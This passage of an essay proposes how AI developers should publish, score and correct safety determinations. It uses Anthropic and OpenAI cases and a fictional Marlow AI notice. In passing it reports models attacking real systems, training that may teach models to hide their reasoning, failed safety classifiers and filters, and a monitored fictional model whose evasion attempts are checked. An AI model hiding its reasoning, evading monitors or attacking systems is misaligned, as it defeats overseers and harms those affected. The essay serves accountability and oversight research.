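Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts. The Next Web reported that Anthropic wrote that its own arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but raised the rating because it had become less certain. This was a reasonable precaution, and Anthropic was right to explain it as one. However, Zvi pointed out that no strict definition seems to separate "very low" from "low" or "medium", so without a probability range, readers cannot tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk has doubled or risen tenfold.

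An update should also explain what the company will do differently. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic would not release a stronger internal model but was not slowing development broadly. Unless the company states how ratings affect its actions, readers cannot tell whether the higher rating affected either decision.

Older documents that cite a revised rating need updating too. Anthropic wrote in its 24 July system card for Claude Opus 5 that it had assessed Claude Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk". Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with broader safeguards. The card was probably accurate at the time, because the incidents became public on 30 July and 4 August. But a customer who finds only the card will take the old rating as current. A dated note at the top, with a link to the new rating,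 would prevent this.

The second change followed from a safeguard failure. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate models that detect and block help with biological weapons. Between May 2025 and April 2026, these did not run on conversations with the outside workers who give feedback on its models. An internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked, so Anthropic had to search the conversations afterwards, using Claude Sonnet 5.

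The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which workers were supposed to try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the exercises chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged, but it doesn't show how many cases of misuse Sonnet 5 missed. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would help, but if staff read 3,000 exchanges and found no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 133,000 of the 133 million exchanges.

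In February, while the classifiers were still off, Anthropic had rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low". After the discovery, it changed the rating for that period to "low" and wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". This is the right way to correct a past rating, because it separates the risk in February from the risk today. Anthropic also published the uncomfortable conclusion that other failures of this kind were now more likely to exist undetected.

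However, Anthropic did not disclose the gap until August, four months after it closed in April. In its system card for Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, Anthropic called this category of risk "very low but not negligible" and referred readers to its most recent Risk Report for the reasons. The rating may have been right by then, since the classifiers were running again, but the reasoning came from an analysis that had overlooked about 50,000 people.

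Anthropic's policy permits this delay. It lets the company report changes to its safeguards in the next Risk Report, and these appear every three to six months. A better rule would require a short correction within 30 days of finding that a safeguard had failed. In May, it might have read:

"We are correcting our February Risk Report, in which we rated this risk 'very low'. We now rate it 'low' for that period. From May 2025 to April 2026, our biological classifiers did not run on conversations with outside workers, and we did not consider those conversations in our report. The classifiers are now running. We are searching past conversations for misuse and will publish the results by 1 August."

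A company should also explain how it checked that a repair worked, because its assurance alone is weak evidence if its earlier fixes and safeguards have failed. Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally let the software that scores its models during training see their written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. More than once, the company believed it had removed almost every cause and then found others. It also found that misconfigured filters had failed, for several generations of models, to keep a set of transcripts about deceptive AI out of the training data.

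Anthropic asked Claude to review part of the draft and published its criticisms. Claude wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and that senior people had disagreed about raising the misalignment rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that with more time it would have addressed two of them in more detail. A body that publishes a document with known weaknesses should give a date for addressing them.

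### Keeping a change log

A change log lists each edit to a published document with its date. OpenAI's system card for Astra has one, as do Anthropic's system cards. Change logs are useful because a company can otherwise replace a file without anyone noticing.

The log for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how to record an edit. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic changed a promise about "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to one about "all future frontier models". It printed both wordings and explained that the new one matched the original promise in an earlier system card, so anyone could check. But the entry appeared just below a change to a test score from 70.7% to 70.6%, where a hurried reader could easily have missed it.

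The log for Claude Opus 4.5 is less helpful. In December 2025, between corrections to typing errors and a caption, Anthropic recorded that it had added a paragraph confirming that it still did not train on the model's written reasoning, but it did not include the paragraph in the log. This claim became important when the August Risk Report disclosed that the practice had failed in later models. The accidental exposure affected 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview.

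Decision bodies should label each log entry with the kind of change and whether it affects a verdict, a promise or a safeguard. They should list entries that affect any of these first, and keep every earlier version of the document online. Anthropic already keeps old versions of its safety policy on its website, some with a marked-up copy showing what changed.

### Telling a clarification from a moved goalpost

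On 26 May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Two days later, it published the old and new texts side by side in the system card for Opus 4.8. The old text comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026).

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "significantly help threat actors" make or obtain such weapons and deploy them | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier |
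| Whom it helps | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| How much of the work | Not stated | All of it, from design to deployment, where the team would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
| Potential harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

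Anthropic called this "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold" in the system card, but wrote on its policy page that it "revises" the threshold. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argued that "revises" was the honest word because the new threshold was strictly harder to cross. It is not strictly harder, since the level of harm came down, but the change in what the model must do is much larger and makes the threshold harder to cross overall.

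Anthropic argued in its defence that its past arguments for finding models below the old threshold would also put them below the new one. This would be true even if the threshold had become harder to cross, because any model below a lower threshold is also below a higher one. To show that it had only clarified the threshold, Anthropic would need to show the reverse, that every model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one.

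There is reason to doubt that. In August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic reported that its models might give significant help to relevant threat actors but did not meet the new threshold. Such a model might well have crossed the threshold under the old wording.

Outsiders can apply four checks to any such change.

| Check | Points to a clarification | Points to a moved goalpost | Anthropic's change in May |
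|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts under both texts | Every model gets the same verdict | A model crosses only under the old text | Possibly different |
| Timing | No verdict is pending | It takes effect just before a verdict | Two days before the Opus 4.8 system card |
| Safeguards | They stay the same or get stronger | They get weaker | Mixed |
| Who proposed it | Someone who does not make the determination | The people who make it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the Board approves them |

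The evidence on safeguards is mixed. Zvi described very strict biological filters on Anthropic's strongest public model, while The Next Web reported that the company had loosened such filters on another model. So the change looks like a revision of the standard after the fact, but not like an excuse to remove protection from the most capable models.

Sometimes a company cannot tell which kind of change it has made. In April, Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated research. It wrote on its policy page that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance, but wrote in the policy's change log that the edit involved "some substantive changes". It redefined the threshold again in July. Under the July definition, the company will not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress steady.

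A ban on loosening thresholds would be a mistake because, as Zvi notes, a company that can never relax a rule will never adopt a strict one. He does object that companies change rules too readily when a model is about to break them. A company could avoid much of the suspicion that it changed a threshold to let a model pass by applying the old threshold to any model already in testing. For the next model, it could publish a verdict under both the old and new thresholds.

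### How central banks answer for errors

Central banks have regular occasions to explain their mistakes. The chair of the Federal Reserve testifies to both houses of Congress twice a year, and the governor of the Bank of England appears before a committee of MPs several times a year. The hearings happen in good times and bad, so legislators can ask questions without first deciding that something has gone wrong.

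The Bank of England also has an automatic duty to explain missed targets. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below its 2% target, the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor, the UK's finance minister. The letter explains why inflation missed the target, what the Bank is doing about it, and when it expects inflation to return to target. If inflation is still outside that range three months later, the governor writes again. Mervyn King wrote the first letter in April 2007, when inflation had reached 3.1%.

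The letters carry no penalty, and they did not stop inflation from reaching 11.1% in October 2022. They are valuable because the Bank does not measure inflation itself and so cannot avoid writing them. An AI company could adopt similar triggers that other people control. For example, it could promise an open letter to its independent board within 14 days if an outside tester shows that a model can do something the company had ruled out, or if a safeguard has been off for more than a week.

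After inflation far exceeded its forecasts, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke to review how it made them. His report, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), found that the Bank's errors had been large but similar to those of other central banks and private forecasters, who had faced the same energy shock. It also found problems specific to the Bank, including badly outdated software and weaknesses in its main economic model. Bernanke made 12 recommendations, including that the Bank routinely study its past errors, publish scenarios showing what would happen if its assumptions were wrong, and drop its fan charts, which show a range of possible outcomes as shaded bands.

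The Bank said it would act on all 12 recommendations. By May 2025 it was publishing worked scenarios alongside its main forecast, and that November it began including each committee member's own reasoning in the minutes.

A review of an AI company could likewise compare the company with its peers. If every developer and institute missed an ability, they probably need better tests, but if only one company missed it, the problem is more likely to be how that company tests or decides. Bernanke's criticism of the fan charts also suggests that a range of probabilities is not enough on its own, because readers need to know what would have to be true for the outcome to fall at either end.

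### Scoring a record

A body that publishes probabilities can measure how accurate they were, usually with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability given for each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared error |
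|---|---|---|
| 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 30% | No | 0.09 |
| 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| Average | | 0.31 |

This body scored worse than it would have by forecasting 50% every time. But nearly all of its score comes from the last forecast, which gave a 10% chance to an event that then happened, and events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. If that event had not happened, the score would have been 0.05.

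With only a few forecasts, luck can easily outweigh skill. Suppose two bodies always say 80%, but the careful body's forecasts come true 80% of the time and the overconfident body's only half the time. Over three forecasts, the careful body has a 10% chance of a Brier score worse than 0.25, and the overconfident body has a 50% chance of a better one. Over 30 forecasts, those chances fall to about 3% and 5%, but an AI company might take a decade to make 30 important determinations.

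If a body estimates a 20% chance that a model would contribute to a serious attack without safeguards, and the company then adds safeguards, nobody can score the forecast because the company never released the model without them.

A body can build a record sooner with smaller predictions that somebody else can settle.

| Prediction | Who settles it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The next model's score on a named test | An outside tester | At the next release |
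| Whether more testing will confirm a precautionary verdict | A government institute | Within weeks or months |
| Whether anyone will find a reliable way around a safeguard | Outside researchers paid to look for one | Within 60 days |
| When a freely downloadable model will match this one | A government institute | Within a year or so |
| Whether a promised safeguard will be running on time | A compliance reviewer | On the promised date |

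OpenAI could have stated its first verdict on Astra as a probability and scored it later. If the company had put the chance of a crossing at 70% on 7 August, its September finding that Astra had crossed the threshold would have given that forecast a Brier score of 0.09. A forecast of 40% would have scored 0.36, which is worse. But OpenAI also made the September finding, and a body that decides the outcomes of its own forecasts can decide them in its own favor.

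A body can also improve its score by adding easy questions. If the body in the table above made another 27 forecasts at 99% and all of them came true, its score would drop from 0.31 to 0.03. A body should therefore register its questions in advance and compare its score with the score of a simple rule, such as assuming that recent trends will continue.

### Who can impose consequences

Boards have the most direct power, because they can overrule or replace executives, but they can only act on problems they hear about. Under its policy, Anthropic tells its Board every quarter about staff reports of possible breaches. It must tell the Board promptly if it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk. It "may" then tell the public, but it would be better to require this.

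Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewers will check whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were right. They could catch a missed deadline, but not a survey with badly designed answer options. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the results.

Reviewers also need to know who interprets the rules. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic broke its policy by giving Mythos Preview to its launch partners before publishing an analysis of the model's risks. The dispute depends on whether giving partners access counted as a public release, a term that Anthropic had not defined, according to the post. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides such questions and also approves releases, so an independent director or outside reviewer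 would be a more credible judge.

Staff often know about a breach before anyone else. Anthropic lets them report breaches anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one Board member must receive it. The company also promises that no agreement will stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. California's SB 53 adds legal protection, but only for employees whose work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Outside workers can also have valuable information. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had obtained a key that gave them unauthorised access to several models, including Mythos Preview. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for weeks.

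Regulators and courts can impose fines, but mostly for breaking specific duties, not for poor judgement. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The European Commission's fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Investors can sue a listed company that misled them, so Anthropic's notices have had more legal weight since it listed.

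Lawmakers can demand answers, though a single member of Congress cannot compel them. In August 2026, US congressman Greg Casar published a letter asking Anthropic about the incidents in which its models had attacked real systems (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was analysing them in depth. Casar (2026) wrote again to object to Anthropic's assurance that its normal safeguards would have prevented three of the incidents, calling this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld the logs. A committee with subpoena power could obtain the logs, and Anthropic could also let a trusted outsider read them in private.

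Penalties can discourage candour if they fall mainly on companies that report their own mistakes. Let P be the cost of a mistake that a company reports, Q the cost of one that it hides and others discover, and d the chance of discovery. A company that considers only its own costs will report the mistake if:

P < d × Q

If outsiders discover one hidden mistake in five, deterring concealment requires a penalty for being caught that is more than five times the penalty for reporting the mistake. Regulators and boards can punish concealment heavily, and can make discovery more likely by protecting the people who report it. Journalists and critics affect how much an organization suffers for reporting its own mistakes. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its failed safeguards, and if Anthropic's openness brings it only bad publicity, its rivals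 will have little reason to follow.

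## A complete determination notice, worked through

The notice below applies the advice of the earlier sections in one document. Marlow AI, its unreleased model Plover-2, the testing firm Calder Security and the nine members of Marlow's independent safety board are all fictional. A comment follows each part.

### The notice

> **FICTIONAL EXAMPLE**
>
> **Marlow AI Safety Board: determination on Plover-2**
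>
> Published Tuesday 2 March 2027, 4.30 p.m. New York time, covering evidence up to 25 February
>
> The board voted 6–3 on 1 March to treat Plover-2 as having crossed Marlow's cyberattack threshold, because we cannot rule out that it has. Of the other three members, two voted to find that it has not crossed the threshold, and one voted to find that it has and to pause development. This finding does not affect the models our customers use today.

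The opening follows the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, December 2025* (2025), which began with the decision, the 5–4 vote and what the other four members wanted. The notice gives a cut-off date for evidence so that readers know which news came too late to be considered. Anthropic sets a similar date for its Risk Reports, no more than 30 days before publication.

> **The threshold and our rule**
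>
> A model crosses this threshold if it "can break into well-defended company networks, without human help, about as often as a professional security tester" (Marlow Safety Framework, version 2.1). Eleven outside experts wrote 40 tasks to test this. Professional testers solved 52% of them. On 11 January, before testing Plover-2, we filed this rule with Calder Security:
>
> - **Crossed:** the model solves 50% or more of the tasks.
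> - **Not crossed:** the 95% interval around its score is entirely below 50%.
> - **Cannot rule out:** any other result.

Testing laboratories have long had to decide what to report when a measurement falls close to a limit. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, call for the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule for deciding pass or fail before measuring, because the same result can pass under one rule and fail under another.

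A rule can also include a safety margin, and someone has to choose whom it protects. In ILAC's example of police speed checks, the margin protects the driver, since officers need to be confident that the car was speeding. Marlow's margin protects the public, because failing to detect a threshold crossing would do more harm than applying needless safeguards.

> **The evidence**
>
> Plover-2 solved 14 of the 40 tasks, or 35%, with a 95% interval (Wilson method) of about 22% to 50.5%. Because the interval reaches our 50% trigger, we cannot rule out a crossing. With one fewer success, our rule would have given "not crossed". We tested the 15 February version of the model, which we had trained not to refuse. It had standard security tools and one attempt at each task, lasting up to eight hours. Nobody was defending the networks, which makes the model look more dangerous than it would be against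 an alert company. However, a real attacker can try again after failing, so allowing only one attempt makes the model look less dangerous. In nine of its 26 failures, the model was still making progress when time ran out.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 things that a company should report about a test of dangerous chemical or biological abilities, and says the list will probably extend easily to cyber. The 28 include the number of tasks, the uncertainty, the version tested, the safeguards that were active and how people performed on the same test.

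The board names its statistical method because the choice of method decided the verdict. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that should capture the true success rate in about 95 of every 100 tests. The simplest formula estimates the error from the score itself:

0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 40) = 20.2% to 49.8%

That interval stops just short of the trigger, so it would have produced a verdict of "not crossed". The Wilson method instead takes each possible true rate and asks whether the observed score would be surprising. If Plover-2's true rate were 50%, the normal range of scores would extend this far down:

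0.50 − 1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50 / 40) = 34.5%

A score of 35% is inside that range, so the board cannot exclude a true rate of 50%.

The Wilson method is the better choice for a test this small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives a zero-width interval to a model that fails every task, which implies that more testing could not change the result. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for similar reasons. But a board that chose even the Wilson method after seeing the score would in effect be choosing its verdict.

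> **The vote**
>
> Okafor (chair), Barros, Doyle, Lindqvist, Mehta and Sato voted "cannot rule out", Reyes and Whitcombe voted "not crossed", and Haddad voted "crossed". Members' written estimates of the chance that Plover-2 has crossed ranged from 2% to 70%, with a middle estimate of 10%. Reyes and Whitcombe write, "Plover-2 failed almost two-thirds of the tasks, on undefended networks. With one fewer success, the board would have cleared it. We would keep the monitoring and run more tests, but let the 240 staff who have just lost access use the model." Haddad writes, "This score is a minimum. If the model had finished six of the nine tasks it was still working on, it would have reached the trigger. Marlow is making it stronger every week while we wait for a second test. Training should stop until we have the result."

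A bare count of 6–3 would not show that the dissenters disagreed with the majority in opposite directions. Readers can check both minority statements because the board has published the facts they rely on. If nobody had dissented, the board should have said so, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend, because readers could not otherwise tell whether the members all agreed or the notice had left out a dissent.

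> We are withholding the tasks and the records of the model's attempts because they would show which defences it can get past. An appendix contains one typical task with the dangerous details removed. All nine board members and three reviewers at Calder have read all of this material, and the government's cyber agency has read the records of the 14 successful attempts. Calder writes, "We scored all 40 attempts. The withheld records support the count of 14, and we found nothing in them that would change the verdict under the board's rule." By 1 September, we will review the decision to withhold this material.

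Under McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard, a company can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it confirms that an independent party received them and that party publishes a statement about them. The statement is only useful if the reviewer could have disagreed. METR did disagree in its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report. It also disclosed that it had drawn on private information from an earlier review. This matters because a reviewer who already knows a company may find its argument easier to follow than a stranger would.

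> Since 1 March, only 60 named staff can use Plover-2. It runs without internet access, and a monitor checks its actions and can stop it. Our framework requires these safeguards for any model that has crossed or may have crossed the threshold. Training continues under them. By 6 April, Calder will test the same version of Plover-2 on 60 new tasks under the same conditions, and we will apply our rule to all 100 tasks together. If Plover-2 succeeds on 50 or more of the 100 (36 or more of the new tasks), we will change the verdict to "crossed" and stop training within 24 hours for at least 30 days while Calder tests our security. We think there is about a 5% chance of this result. If it succeeds on 41 to 49 (27 to 35 of the new tasks), we will keep the verdict and the safeguards. If it succeeds on 40 or fewer (26 or fewer of the new tasks), we will change the verdict to "not crossed" and vote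 on which safeguards to lift. We will not release Plover-2 before 1 June, whatever the result. The board can end a pause early only if defenders need the model to fix a flaw that attackers are already using, and it will publish its reasons within three days. Our next review is on 13 April 2027, and we will publish a notice that day even if testing is unfinished.

The plan follows the six-part format for next steps described earlier and assigns Calder to confirm whether the model has met the trigger. The board also fixed the number of new tasks so that it couldn't keep testing until it got an answer it liked.

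### The same facts in a poor notice

> **FICTIONAL EXAMPLE OF A POOR NOTICE**
>
> Safety is at the heart of everything we do at Marlow AI. After rigorous testing with leading experts, our independent safety board has found no conclusive evidence that Plover-2 has dangerous cyber capabilities. The model completed only 35% of a set of highly demanding tasks. As a precaution, the board has approved additional safeguards, and development is continuing responsibly. We plan to share more in the coming weeks.

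Marlow's lawyers could defend each of these sentences separately. Together they would mislead almost anyone.

| Wording | What a reader would wrongly infer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "no conclusive evidence" | The board found the model to be below the threshold | The board could not rule out a crossing |
| "only 35%" | The model is far from dangerous | The trigger was 50%, professionals scored 52%, and the interval reached 50.5% |
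| "the board has approved" | All nine members agreed | The vote was 6–3, with dissent in both directions |
| "As a precaution" | Marlow chose the safeguards and can drop them when it likes | Its framework requires them |
| "continuing responsibly" | Nobody objected to further training | One member wanted it paused |
| "in the coming weeks" | Nothing important is pending | A second test could stop training in six weeks |
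| No mention of withheld material | Marlow has published everything relevant | It has withheld all the tasks and attempts |

A hospital security team that read this version would have no reason to bring its own upgrades forward. The team also could not hold Marlow to anything later, because the company has not named a date, a number or a condition.

### The update six weeks later

> **FICTIONAL EXAMPLE**
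>
> **Marlow AI Safety Board: updated determination on Plover-2**
>
> Published Tuesday 13 April 2027, 4.30 p.m. New York time. This updates our notice of 2 March, which remains online unchanged.
>
> On 2 March we wrote that we "cannot rule out" that Plover-2 has crossed our cyberattack threshold. On 12 April the board voted 8–1 that it has crossed. We changed the verdict because of new evidence; the threshold, the rule and the version of the model we tested are the same.
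>
> | Test | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | First set | 14 of 40 | 35% | 22% to 50.5% |
> | Second set | 36 of 60 | 60% | 47% to 71% |
> | Combined | 50 of 100 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
>
> The combined score is exactly at our trigger. The model's true rate could as easily be slightly below 50% as slightly above it. We call this a crossing because the rule we set in January counts 50% as one. With one fewer success, our verdict would still be "cannot rule out".
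>
> If the two sets were equally hard, a gap this wide would arise by chance only once or twice in 100 times. Different experts wrote the second set, and it may have been easier. Calder will ask five experts who have not seen the results to rate the difficulty of all 100 tasks, and will publish their ratings by 11 May.
>
> In March we gave this outcome a 5% chance. We relied too heavily on 40 tasks from one group of experts.

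OpenAI's 1 September 2026 update on Astra shows why a body should quote its earlier determination. The company referred to its earlier assessment that Astra "might reach" the Critical level, but in August it had written that it could not rule out that the model had already reached it. A reader who saw only the update would think the first warning had been milder.

The board is also right not to overstate its certainty. ILAC notes that when a measurement falls exactly on a limit, there can be up to a 50% chance that the true value is on the wrong side. The verdict has changed because the rule needed a cutoff.

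Adding the two sets together is the weakest step. Bowyer and colleagues warn against treating different groups of tasks as one large sample, so the combined interval of 40% to 60% is probably too narrow. Taken separately, the first set gives "cannot rule out" and the second gives "crossed". The board should have decided in March what it would do if the sets disagreed.

> In March, Haddad voted for "crossed", arguing that the first score understated the model because it had run out of time. The second result supports that conclusion but does not test the reason, because we kept the same time limit. Haddad also wanted training to stop. We let it continue for six weeks under the March safeguards, and our logs show no attempt by the model to get around them. Eight of us still think that was reasonable given what we knew, but Haddad does not. We have not yet tested the version those six weeks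 produced, but will before training resumes. Reyes and Whitcombe argued in March that one task should not decide a verdict. One task has now decided it in the other direction, so we are checking the difficulty of both sets. Whitcombe voted with the majority this time. Reyes dissents and writes: "The board has averaged a hard test with what may be an easy one. I would stay with 'cannot rule out' until Calder reports." Training stopped at 9 a.m. today and will not resume before our next review on 13 May 2027. The March safeguards remain in force, and we are still withholding the same kinds of material, all of which Calder has read. If Calder finds that the second set was easier, we will explain whether the verdict stands.

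The board credits Haddad's conclusion separately from the reason for it, because a dissenter can be right by luck. It also reviews its own decision to let training continue. Anthropic similarly requires its Risk Reports to discuss whether certain decisions to use models internally still look reasonable given new information.

An update should also include the status of any work the body had restricted. OpenAI did this in September, when it disclosed that it had restarted a large training run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller ones.

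### A checklist for judging a real notice

McCaslin and colleagues give each item in a report 1 point if the company satisfies it, half a point if the company partly satisfies it, and 0 otherwise. The checklist below uses the same scale, and its last column shows example scores for OpenAI's first notice on Astra, from 7 August 2026.

That notice gets 2 points out of 10. Later evidence supported the verdict despite the low score, and OpenAI published within a day of reaching it. A body working that quickly can issue a short notice at once and give a date for the rest. A high score would not guarantee a sound verdict, because a company can report a badly designed test in full. If time is short, questions 3 and 4 should come first, because nobody outside can judge the verdict without those answers.

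| | Question | OpenAI, 7 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can you identify the version of the model, the people who decided, and the version of the framework they applied? | Partly. It names the model and the framework, but not who decided |
| 2 | Does the notice quote the threshold exactly and give the verdict in the same terms? | Partly. It leaves out the words "tool-augmented" |
| 3 | What result would have changed the verdict, and did the body fix that before testing? | No |
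| 4 | Is there a score, with the number of tasks, an interval and the test conditions? | No |
| 5 | Does each limit of the evidence come with its direction, towards more danger or less? | No |
| 6 | How did the members vote, and what did each dissenter want instead? If nobody dissented, does the notice state that? | No |
| 7 | What is missing, why, and which outsiders have read it? | No |
| 8 | Which safeguards are running today, and which are only planned? | Yes |
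| 9 | Do the next steps have dates, conditions and someone outside the company to confirm them? | No. It promises outside tests, but gives no dates |
| 10 | When is the next notice due? If this is an update, does it quote the old verdict and explain the change? | No date |
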